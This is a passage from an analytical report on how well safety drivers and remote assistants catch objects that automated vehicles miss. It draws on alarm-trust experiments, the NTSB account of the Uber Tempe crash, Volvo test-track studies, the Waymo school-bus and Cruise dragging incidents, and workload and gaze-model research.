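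In the initial experiment, 56 students accepted or rejected each light without being able to check it, while also doing mental arithmetic. When only 10% of the red lights were correct, students responded to about 16% of them by the second half of the session. Of the 35 students in the three conditions where at most half of the red lights were correct, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Ignoring the lights like this, known as the "cry wolf" effect, is a sensible way to collect points in the experiment, but it means that people also ignore real faults.

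The next experiment let participants check the raw data, though checking took time away from the other task, and the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. The improvement depended on how much other work participants had to do, but not on how much effort a check took.

That is good evidence for giving people raw data to deal with false positives. The steam over the drain, like a doubtful red light, gives the operator a particular spot to check.

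An omission is more like a wrong green light, and the students rarely questioned those, at least when they had no raw data. In the three conditions with the most trustworthy green lights, every student accepted at least 90% of them during the second half. In one of these conditions, the alarm system's hit and false alarm rates imply that about one green light in seven was wrong. Accepting them was still the best strategy, because a student who rejected them all would have been wrong six times out of seven. The students lost trust in the green lights only when 59% were wrong, and even then only two rejected nearly all of them.

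A green light is also easier to question than a patch of road where the automation has marked nothing. Each light belonged to a particular container, and the student had five seconds to decide about it, so the student at least knew what to doubt.

People may also use raw data unevenly when they have it. Günzler and Manzey, in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, describe evidence that people will accept a little uncertainty when they follow an alarm but not when they contradict it. If the same is true of an object view, an operator would look carefully at the video before overruling a marked obstacle, but might accept an apparently clear road without checking. The opposite would be safer, because stopping for a phantom obstacle usually does less harm than driving into a person. The evidence concerns alarms, though, so whether an empty road on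 a screen has the same effect would need to be tested.

### From X-rays and hillsides to a street

A pedestrian in daylight is much easier to recognise than a faint tumour. Almost everyone has a lifetime of practice at recognising people, and few operators would clearly see a person in the road and dismiss them because they had no box. If much of the loss in mammography came from readers dismissing what they saw, operators should miss far fewer pedestrians in plain view, though they could still miss some by not looking in the right place.

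Movement can make an unmarked target easier or harder to notice. A person stepping off the kerb can catch the eye in a way that a spot on an X-ray can't, especially if the vehicle has stopped and the background is still. When the vehicle is moving, everything in the video moves and the pedestrian stands out less. Boxes that move with the traffic may also compete more strongly for attention than printed prompts do. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments that progressed from still scenes on a desktop to moving scenes in virtual reality. Cues improved search overall, but there was a trend towards missing an important, less expected target that had no cue. The trend is not firm evidence, but it gives no reason to think that movement removes the problem.

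The operator is at a clearer disadvantage on time. The mammogram readers could study each film, but a remote assistant may feel pressure to answer within seconds, and a remote driver must respond that quickly. An assistant whose vehicle is safely stopped could take longer, though, if the company allowed it.

Training and experience do not seem to be enough on their own. The mammogram readers all worked in breast screening, and the radar analysts were experts. In the terrain experiment, Army personnel were no better than civilians at finding the land mines. Experience can also make the problem worse, because people who have used a good system for a long time have good reason to trust it.

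The unusual test conditions could have made the results better or worse than they would be in real work. Half the mammography cases were cancers, and the software missed two-thirds of those cancers. Targets this frequent keep people looking. But the readers were not warned about the software's misses, whereas a company could warn its operators.

These differences suggest a 25-point loss is probably too high an estimate for a pedestrian standing in the open in good light. It may be more accurate for a dark figure half hidden by a van door, where the operator has to decide whether an ambiguous shape is a person. Detectors tend to have trouble with such figures too, so a test with only easy-to-see pedestrians would miss many of the cases where an operator most needs to disagree with the object view.

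## Can a safety driver catch a missed object in time?

A safety driver looks at the street through the windscreen, without the compression and delay of a video link, and can brake immediately. But the car keeps moving while the driver works out whether it will stop by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the safety driver intervened too late.

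### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one operator on board. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

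| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | No response |
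| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown |

The system misclassified the pedestrian but did not miss her. It detected her from about 107 m away and tracked her until the impact. Each time the software changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions, which made the error worse. Without that history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted long enough, the software expected the supposed vehicle or bicycle to continue along its own lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only after consistently labelling them as a pedestrian,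 which it never did here.

The car did not brake even when the software recognised the danger. To avoid braking violently for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay for emergencies that required braking harder than 7 m/s². During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began. By the time it ended, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

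Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

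The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which was near the bottom of the centre console. She was looking down there for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

### What the screen in the Uber could have revealed

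The operator told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records show she had not used it for 19 minutes. While the car was moving, the tablet displayed the route and the car's progress. The NTSB describes no object view, so even an attentive operator could not have checked the detected objects against the road.

The tablet was mainly for keeping records. Operators used one or two touches to tag events such as a stopped school bus, odd behaviour by the automation or an equipment fault. When they took control, two icons appeared for ten seconds so they could record whether the situation had been hazardous. These tasks came after an event and took the operator's eyes off the road.

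An object view would have shown something at the pedestrian's position, with a label that kept changing. The changes might have made an operator suspicious, but anyone looking at the road would have seen a woman walking towards the car's lane, which is a much better reason to brake. A marked object could even have reassured the operator by suggesting that the car had detected the pedestrian and would avoid her.

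Uber's rules would also have made such a screen less useful. The company expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system misclassified an object. An operator following that rule has to judge whether the car will act, which leaves less time to brake.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 74 m away, and after that the pedestrian would have been where drivers normally look. The lower estimate seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. That estimate is cautious because a car braking to a stop covers only about half as much ground as one that keeps its speed for the same time. A calculation based on distance shows that the operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds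 after the bend before braking and still stopped in time.

These figures show how much time was available, but the operator was watching her phone, so the crash is not evidence of how an attentive operator would have used that time.

### Seeing the object and still not braking

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested people who were looking at the road. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car or a full rubbish bag in the lane. The test car braked by itself in one experiment, but in the other two it neither braked nor gave a warning. In those two, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With so few drivers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

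The researchers had told these drivers about the car's limits, including that they might have to intervene for objects in the lane, and 60 of them had received classroom training. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and, where the rules required it, their hands on the wheel. Neither the instructions nor the reminders prevented the crashes.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. The object was briefly visible from 206 m away before the vehicle in front hid it again. It reappeared about 60 m ahead, roughly three seconds away. The drivers who crashed were generally later to look surprised, put their hands on the wheel, steer and brake, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to these reaction times.

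Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. But they rated their trust after the event, and those who had just hit something might have overstated it to explain why they had not acted. An earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, has the same weakness.

These drivers could already see the object but did not realise that the car would do nothing about it. An object view might have helped by showing an empty lane where the bag was, though neither paper reports testing one. A safety driver can see the hazard on the road and may be able to see on the screen whether the car has detected it, which seems to be the best argument for giving them a second view.

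Professional safety drivers might do better than Volvo's office staff and engineers because they know they are testing an unfinished system. But they also have more time to get used to it working well; the Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The test track probably made the Volvo participants less cautious, since a backup safety driver rode with them and an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish is less alarming than a person.

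In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, drivers supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed also began their first manoeuvre later, and came closer to a collision, than when they drove by hand. For a pedestrian approaching from the left, when drivers first looked differed between the two conditions only if the pedestrian did not step out, and the researchers suspect that this difference was due to chance. The delay may therefore come more from deciding to act than from failing to look.

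### Steering with the automation or only watching it

The motorcycle study described earlier, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared two ways for a driver to share control with a car that silently steers towards a motorcycle. Its 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming vehicles. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h, so participants could avoid a collision only by steering. Each person drove once by hand and completed eight automated drives of about 103 seconds.

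In four of those drives, the person and the automation could both apply force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other four, the automation steered alone until the person turned the wheel hard enough to take over. People reacted 1.33 standard deviations later when they had to take over (p < 0.001). They also came closer to hitting the motorcycle, with a minimum time to collision 0.35 standard deviations shorter (p = 0.03).

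The paper does not report reaction times in seconds or the number of crashes, so its results cannot show how often a safety driver would catch an error like this. The researchers also used different methods to detect the start of a reaction in the two arrangements, which could account for some of the delay. Still, the results suggest that a person who is already steering is better prepared to correct the car. Simply holding the wheel did not help in the Volvo experiments, and Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering above it.

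Participants also rated their control higher on drives in which they had reacted later (p = 0.014). A company should therefore be wary of treating its safety drivers' reports of feeling in control as evidence that they could intervene in time.

### A time budget at 40 mph

Suppose a safety driver traveling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) sees a pedestrian in the road and checks the object view before deciding whether to brake. The first four times below are assumptions for an alert driver whose foot is already above the brake. The last is calculated from the 0.92 g of braking that police measured for the Uber car at the Tempe site.

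| Step | Time | Distance | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at the screen and back | 1.0 s | 17.9 m | 17.9 m |
| Recognise that the pedestrian is missing from it | 0.7 s | 12.5 m | 30.4 m |
| Decide that the car will not react | 0.8 s | 14.3 m | 44.8 m |
| Press the brake | 0.3 s | 5.4 m | 50.1 m |
| Brake to a stop | 2.0 s | 17.8 m | 67.9 m |

A driver who compares the raw feed with the object view can stop in time only if the pedestrian is at least 68 m away when the driver looks at the screen. A driver who ignores the screen and brakes for the pedestrian needs about 36 m to stop, assuming 0.7 seconds to recognise the danger and 0.3 seconds to press the brake. If the pedestrian is 50 m ahead, this driver stops with 14 m to spare, but the driver who checks the screen reaches the pedestrian at 40 mph, just as the brakes begin to work. At 60 m, the driver who checks the screen would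 still hit the pedestrian at about 27 mph.

The car also travels another 17.9 m for each second the safety driver waits to see whether it slows down. On a wet road that allows only 0.5 g of braking, a driver who makes the full comparison first needs about 83 m to stop.

In Tempe, comparing the raw feed with the object view would have taken slightly too long. An attentive operator coming out of the bend had about 2.6 seconds to start braking, but the first four steps take 2.8 seconds. Reacting directly to the pedestrian would have taken only one second. In the Volvo experiments, those four steps would have used 54 of the 60 m between the driver and the object, leaving almost no room to brake, though the driver might still have been able to steer around it.

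A driver watching video would have had even less time than one looking through the windscreen. The Uber car's forward cameras show the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact, when she was roughly 39 m away. A person who reacted to that video within one second would have needed about 41 m to stop, even with no network delay. A police officer driving the same car under the same lighting a few nights later could see a similarly dressed colleague from 194 m. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there, but NTSB investigators also found the road much easier to see at night than the video suggested.

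An object view is more useful when the driver has more time. At 40 mph, a driver has more than five seconds before reaching a stopped lorry 100 m ahead, and a driver waiting at a red light can check whether the screen shows everyone on the crossing. Driving more slowly also helps. At 25 mph, the limit Uber adopted when it resumed testing, the same comparison needs only about 38 m.

For sudden hazards, the safest rule is to brake whenever a careful person driving by hand would, and look at the screen afterwards. This leads to more unnecessary takeovers, and the driver doesn't find out whether the car would have reacted in time, though engineers can investigate that later in a simulation. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian from about 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

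### One person for the road and one for the screen

A second crew member can look at the screen while the driver watches the road. Uber used two-person crews until autumn 2017. The driver watched the road, ready to take over, while an "event tagger" in the passenger seat used a laptop to monitor the car's path and note anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars.

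The NTSB concluded that removing the second person increased the demands on the driver and eliminated a safeguard. A second person can spot hazards and remind the driver to pay attention. The Tempe operator would probably have found it harder to watch television with a colleague beside her. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' Cruise used two people in its test cars.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car. The driver only had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, while the passenger tagged events and monitored the road and the automation. Uber trained the pairs to communicate and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance called for either a second person or enhanced training for a single driver in tests above 25 mph. By the time of the NTSB's report, all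 the developers testing there used two people.

A driver and passenger who divide the work can still fail to notice that the system missed an object. If the driver sees a pedestrian and the passenger sees an empty road on the screen, neither knows about the mismatch until one of them speaks. The passenger could compare the two views, but would then have to warn the driver, who still has to react. At 40 mph, the car travels another 17.9 m during a one-second warning. For a sudden hazard, the passenger probably helps most by taking over the tagging, so that the driver can keep looking at the road.

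The NTSB report does not measure how much safer a second person makes testing. Uber may have had the data to investigate this, because its cars had cameras facing the operators both before and after the change in crew size. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in video it reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018, but the report does not separate them by crew size. Even that breakdown would be a poor guide, because Uber checked the video only occasionally, usually after someone reported a problem. A random sample of video from the same routes could show whether operators looked away less often, or for shorter periods, when someone sat beside them.

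## What do incidents show about remote staff who had live video?

A remote assistant whose vehicle has stopped has more time to look than a safety driver travelling at 40 mph. Even so, a Waymo agent assisting a stopped vehicle in Austin, Texas, gave the wrong answer on 12 January 2026. In San Francisco in October 2023, remote staff at Cruise received video and sound from a robotaxi that had hit a pedestrian, but the car moved again before they could act on either.

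### A wrong answer about a school bus

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin case. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of a wide street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance team the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it, and no crash occurred.

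The vehicle had stopped and requested help. The remote staff member missed signals that were present, and their answer told the vehicle to disregard them. The ADS did not reject the bad advice, perhaps because a system uncertain enough to request help has little basis for rejecting the answer.

The NTSB has not published what was on the agent's screen or why the agent answered "No". Waymo's staff normally have live exterior video, but several things could have gone wrong with it or with the way the agent read it:

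- The first three cars passed between the Waymo and the bus, so they may have hidden the stop arms for a moment.
- A frozen frame could have caught the strobing lights while they were dark, though the stop arms would still have been visible.
- The question has two parts, and "No" could mean either that the signals were off or that the vehicle was not a school bus.
- Four drivers had just gone past, which might have suggested that the bus was not loading.

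Network delay is a less likely cause. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent received outdated information, but Waymo's typical delay is a fraction of a second, and the signals were apparently active from before the question until after the car left. The office also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, but its findings link the missing licences to Waymo's overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan.

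Whatever caused the error, the agent did not have to search for anything. The vehicle had stopped, the light was good, and the question was about a large object on the screen. Finding a pedestrian the system had missed, without being prompted, would be harder. We can't tell from one wrong answer how often agents make such mistakes, but it shows that an agent with live video can answer even a direct question incorrectly.

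The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warns against guessing at the cause before then.

Most of Waymo's other school bus violations are not known to involve a remote agent, so they are evidence about the software rather than about people watching video. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo blames a software change for a group of incidents that led to 12 citations in autumn 2025. Its cars stopped for a bus, then drove on because the software classified them as being in the bus's way. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles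 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo's fix.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian near Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise filed the law firm's report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The times below come from Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which combines the timelines from the two investigations.

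| Seconds after impact | What the car did | What remote staff had |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Classified her as a pedestrian for the last time | Nothing yet |
| 0 | Hit her at 18.6 mph and registered a side impact | Nothing yet |
| 1.78 | Came to a stop | Probably nothing yet |
| 1.83 | Began to pull over, dragging her | Probably nothing yet |
| "Within seconds" | Was probably pulling over | A three-second clip of the collision |
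| Within 5 | Was still pulling over | Live video and audio |
| 5.8 | Detected wheel slip and began to slow down | Live video and audio |
| 8.8 | Stopped for good, after about 20 feet | Live video and audio |

The software treated the crash as a side impact, but the car had run over a woman. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent also found that the software had failed to detect the woman's location and had the car's position wrong. Because of these errors, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

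This was a real omission of the kind a raw feed might reveal. Koopman reports that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs stayed visible in the wide-angle camera on the car's left side. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them, so an object view would probably have shown nobody under the car. (Lidar was less useful than video here, because the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her.)

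It is unclear whether the remote staff saw the pedestrian's legs. Each of Cruise's agents in Scottsdale, Arizona, had three computer screens, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024). Luu's detailed summary of the Quinn Emanuel report describes the clip the agents received as low-resolution, with four camera views and sound. One operator told Cruise's internal review that they saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and saw and heard the bump. Another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

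Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The two statements do not quite support that, since neither mentions a person under the moving car. One operator may have known that the car had hit someone, and the other that it was moving, without either connecting the two facts.

It would be hard to establish now what the remote staff could see. Cruise interviewed two operators about a week after the crash but had laid them off by the time the law firm Quinn Emanuel sought to speak to them. One declined and the other did not respond, so the firm relied on notes from the earlier interviews. It did not consider the missing interviews essential, but it was investigating what Cruise had told officials rather than what the staff could see.

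### Could they have stopped the car?

The remote staff had no realistic chance to keep the car from moving again, because it stood still for only 0.05 seconds. Someone already watching its live video would have had 1.83 seconds from the impact to understand the scene and get a stop command to the car, but Koopman notes that Cruise had no continuous remote safety supervisor.

The clip could not have helped in time either. Luu says it covered the three seconds after the collision, while Koopman says it showed only the collision. If Luu is right, the clip included the start of the dragging, but the car had already been moving for more than a second when the recording ended.

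Remote staff could perhaps have shortened the dragging. If they connected five seconds after the impact, 3.8 seconds remained before the final stop, and the car was about to slow down by itself. But accounts of when they connected conflict. In a message that Luu quotes, Cruise's chief operating officer said the car moved before the remote connection, whereas the operator remembered a car that was still pulling over. The officer also mentioned an "e-stop" without making clear whether a person or the car triggered it.

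Other Cruise employees had much longer to look at footage that evening, but none of the employees whom Quinn Emanuel interviewed indicated that they had known about the dragging then. Two people recalled some talk of the car's second movement that night or early the next morning. At 9:32 p.m. the car sent a better, 14-second video with nine camera views, but it had no sound and ended before the car pulled over. More than 200 people passed through the company's online "war room" that night and the next day. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, an engineering director reported that data from the first remote session showed the car driving forward another one or two car lengths, and that the session's video moved vertically. The remote session had therefore contained evidence of the dragging, but finding it required time and a reason to look.

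When Cruise showed the full 45-second video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments on 3 October, an official also noticed, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting were shocked, apparently because they had not known. The recording covered the whole event, Cruise played it several times, and nobody had to make a driving decision. Raw video can reveal an omission under those conditions, but remote assistants rarely work under them.

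The choice of cameras matters too. A later video that Cruise showed California's Department of Motor Vehicles left out the lower front cameras, which gave the clearest view of the impact and the pullover. If the four views in the operators' first clip also left out the most useful cameras, even a careful operator could have missed the legs.

Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian and then lost her. A Waymo waited in a similar way after hitting a student in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the car stayed in its lane, a remote agent called 911, and the agent later directed it to the kerb. But the student had already walked away, so the agent did not have to work out whether anyone was under the car. Waiting would have given Cruise's operators time to check, but the outcome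 would then have depended on their answer, and in Austin the car waited but remote staff gave it the wrong answer.

### Why there is no catch rate

If the Austin agent had answered "Yes", the Waymo would have waited, the bus would have driven off, and the NTSB would have had no incident to investigate. When remote staff catch the automation's mistake, the result usually looks like an uneventful stop. Companies have little reason to publish these catches, and people on the street can't tell that they happened.

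Many failures also go unnoticed. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and Koopman thinks this is the main reason most of the reports come from that city. In Atlanta, someone has to see a violation for it to be reported. If an agent overlooks a pedestrian and the pedestrian steps back onto the pavement, there may be no report.

The same public record could therefore come from very good operators or very poor ones. Suppose 2% of the omissions that remote staff don't catch lead to a published incident.

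| Omissions on staff screens | Caught | Missed | Catch rate | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 99% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 2 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 2 |

These numbers are invented. Nobody outside the companies can replace them with real ones, because that would require a count of the omissions visible on staff screens, and the companies have not released even their rates of remote help.

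Public accounts of incidents often lack the detail needed to learn from them. Koopman describes a Waymo that drove through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell, but the account does not establish what the operator could see. Company accounts can also be misleading. In a California Public Utilities Commission declaration (CPUC, 2023), an official recalls a Cruise employee saying that the company's car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The employee did not mention that the car had then moved again.

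Regulators can demand better records. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for all video of remote staff's involvement in school bus incidents and for an account of how the company changes its remote assistance interface. It also asked for video of each incident beside a synchronised picture of the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. If the records also included the remote agent's screen and answer, investigators would have most of what they need to tell whether the agent overlooked something visible. But the request covers incidents only up to its date, 3 December 2025, so it does not include the January case in Austin.

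The public may not see such records either. NHTSA asked Waymo similar questions about the Santa Monica crash, including when the car requested remote assistance, where the assistant was and how long the network delay was. The answers are blank in the version of Waymo's reply that NHTSA has published.

Even complete incident files would cover only cases where something went wrong. To estimate a catch rate, a company would also have to review ordinary sessions. Reviewers could search the stored video for relevant objects missing from the object view and check whether the agent had reacted to them. If one session in 1,000 contained a visible omission, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about ten such omissions. If agents had missed three of those ten, the true miss rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The company could find omissions faster by reviewing sessions where its software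 detected an object late, but that sample would leave out objects the software never detected.

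## What does a second view cost in workload and attention?

Comparing a raw feed with an object view takes time and attention that an operator could otherwise spend on the vehicle's request or on the next vehicle. Most experiments on workload in remote assistance compare ways of giving the vehicle instructions, so they provide little evidence about how much work this comparison adds. The DLR left-turn study is more relevant, since its boxes lowered self-rated mental demand in fog. But those boxes were an overlay, so the study did not measure the time and attention needed to look back and forth between two pictures.

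### How researchers measure workload and attention

In the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers often average the six ratings into one score. The questionnaire is quick, but the ratings depend on people's memory and on what they consider demanding.

A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. Participants do it alongside the main task, and researchers measure how much their performance on it drops when the main task gets harder. The mental arithmetic in the alarm experiments described earlier is an example. Decision time is an even simpler measure, but a quick answer can mean that the display was clear or that the person skipped a check.

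Eye trackers record where someone looks. A common measure is percentage dwell time, which *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* defines as the share of time a person's attention goes to a particular area, such as one screen. But people can look at something without understanding it, as the Volvo drivers showed when they hit an object while looking straight at it.

An operator who never compares the two views would probably report a low workload, answer quickly and have capacity left for a secondary task. Low workload is therefore a good result only if the operator also catches objects the automation missed, so researchers need to measure both in the same experiment.

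### The Karlsruhe study

Nick, Käppler and Deml (2025), in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, compared three ways of helping an automated vehicle from a workstation with three stacked screens. The top screen played recorded video of real streets on a rainy day, with side-mirror views in the lower corners. The middle screen showed a dashboard with the reported problem, connection status, a satellite map and vehicle data. The bottom screen, a touch screen, showed a simplified view from above, with a blue rectangle marking the obstacle. Participants therefore had camera video and something like an object view, but the researchers had drawn that view themselves and put no perception errors in it.

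Eighteen people aged 19 to 35 handled the same six situations with each method. For perception modification, they pressed a button to label the obstacle as free space, a static object or a dynamic object, which is simpler than drawing a polygon as in the 2021 tool. For trajectory guidance, they drew a path with a pen, and for waypoints, they tapped points along the road. They filled in the NASA-TLX after each block of six situations.

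| Method | Mean workload, 1 to 21 (standard deviation) | Mean time per request (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception modification | 4.98 (2.34) | 28.1 s (6.8) |
| Trajectory guidance | 6.91 (3.38) | 33.6 s (13.5) |
| Waypoints | 6.21 (2.94) | 36.3 s (14.8) |

In the abstract, Nick and colleagues report no significant difference in workload scores between the methods. In the results section, however, they report a significant overall difference (p = .015), with perception modification less demanding than trajectories (p = .042) or waypoints (p = .030). The abstract may refer to the six separate workload ratings. Five of those did not differ significantly, and the sixth, effort, differed overall (p = .037) but not between any two methods.

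The results section is the better guide because it reports the statistical tests. The differences in time were not significant (p = .135), but the sample of only 18 makes this finding uncertain. Nick and colleagues calculate that a follow-up would need at least 36 people. People became faster with practice, and some videos took longer the first time people saw them, especially those with pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users.

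Participants unsurprisingly found pressing one of three buttons easier than drawing a path. The result doesn't show how the second view affected workload or attention, because every participant had all three screens throughout.

The researchers installed four cameras to record which screen people looked at, but the paper reports no gaze results. Participants also rated the relevance of several kinds of information on a scale from 1 to 7. All 18 gave the front video a 7, while the mirrors averaged 5.0, sensor information 2.4 and the map 1.7. They did not rate the view from above. These ratings suggest that operators would keep using the video if they had both views, though what people consider relevant may differ from where they look.

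*Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles* (Nick, Lamesic and Deml, 2026), a conference poster from the same institute, describes a test of a similar workstation with 35 people, who either chose a plan that the system suggested or drew a path. The average NASA-TLX workload score was about 47 out of 100 with either method, and average completion times were 17 to 20 seconds. Converted to the same scale, the averages in the earlier study were only 20 to 30, although people took longer over each request. NASA-TLX scores from separate experiments therefore do not compare well. To find out how a second view affects workload and attention, researchers would have to give the same people the same task with and without it.

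### Several vehicles at once

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested what happens when all the requests in a trial arrive at once. In a simulator, 23 people used a single monitor to guide one to four vehicles through motorway roadworks. They had 120 seconds to resolve the requests. They chose from suggested paths, placed waypoints or drew a trajectory, while the vehicles handled speed and collision avoidance.

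| Simultaneous requests | Mean workload (20-point NASA-TLX scale) | Average time available per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 120 s |
| 2 | 7.77 | 60 s |
| 3 | 8.85 | 40 s |
| 4 | 9.54 | 30 s |

People also missed more requests and left vehicles waiting longer as the number of vehicles grew, most of all when they had to draw trajectories. Guidance accuracy declined less. With four vehicles, the total deviation from the middle of the lane over the trial was about four times as large as with one, so each vehicle strayed about as much as a single vehicle did. A second measure, which adjusted for the distance each vehicle travelled, rose by about a quarter. Participants seem to have coped mainly by making vehicles wait.

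With one request, people looked almost only at the main panel. With two or more, they spent slightly over 60% of the time on it and about 30% on a secondary panel, which showed another vehicle. That split hardly changed between two requests and four. A second picture can evidently take a large share of an operator's attention, but a raw feed that only confirms the object view would probably take less than this panel did, since the panel showed a vehicle that needed help.

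Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate. They favour two, saying that satisfaction was highest with that number. Their results do not seem to support this. Lower scores on their scale mean greater satisfaction, and two requests scored 0.47, compared with −0.86 for one. Either they misread the scale in their discussion or one of the figures is a misprint.

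Comparing the views also reduces how many vehicles one person can help. Suppose a request takes 28 seconds, as with perception modification in Karlsruhe, and a careful comparison adds 10 seconds. A company then needs about 36% more staff time to answer the same number of requests. If it doesn't hire more people, the vehicles wait longer or the operators skip the comparison.

### Where an operator is likely to look

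The computer model of a pilot's gaze described earlier builds on a simpler one called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Each place a person could look at gets a score:

attraction = sS − fF + eE + vV

S is how much the place stands out, F is the effort of looking there, E is how often the information there changes, and V is how much that information matters for the task. The lowercase letters are weights. Wickens and colleagues report that SEEV accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how light-aircraft pilots divided their gaze in simulator studies, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

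With two views, an operator's expectancy of change in the object view is separate from the expectancy of a mismatch with the video. The object view changes constantly because traffic moves, so the operator may look at it often. But mismatches almost never appear, so the operator can look at both views all day without checking one against the other.

The example below therefore treats cross-checking as a separate place to look, which extends the model beyond what Wickens and colleagues tested. The ratings are invented, and the weights are all 1.

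| What the operator could attend to | S | F | E | V | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported problem | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Cross-checking, new operator | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Cross-checking, after months of agreement | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

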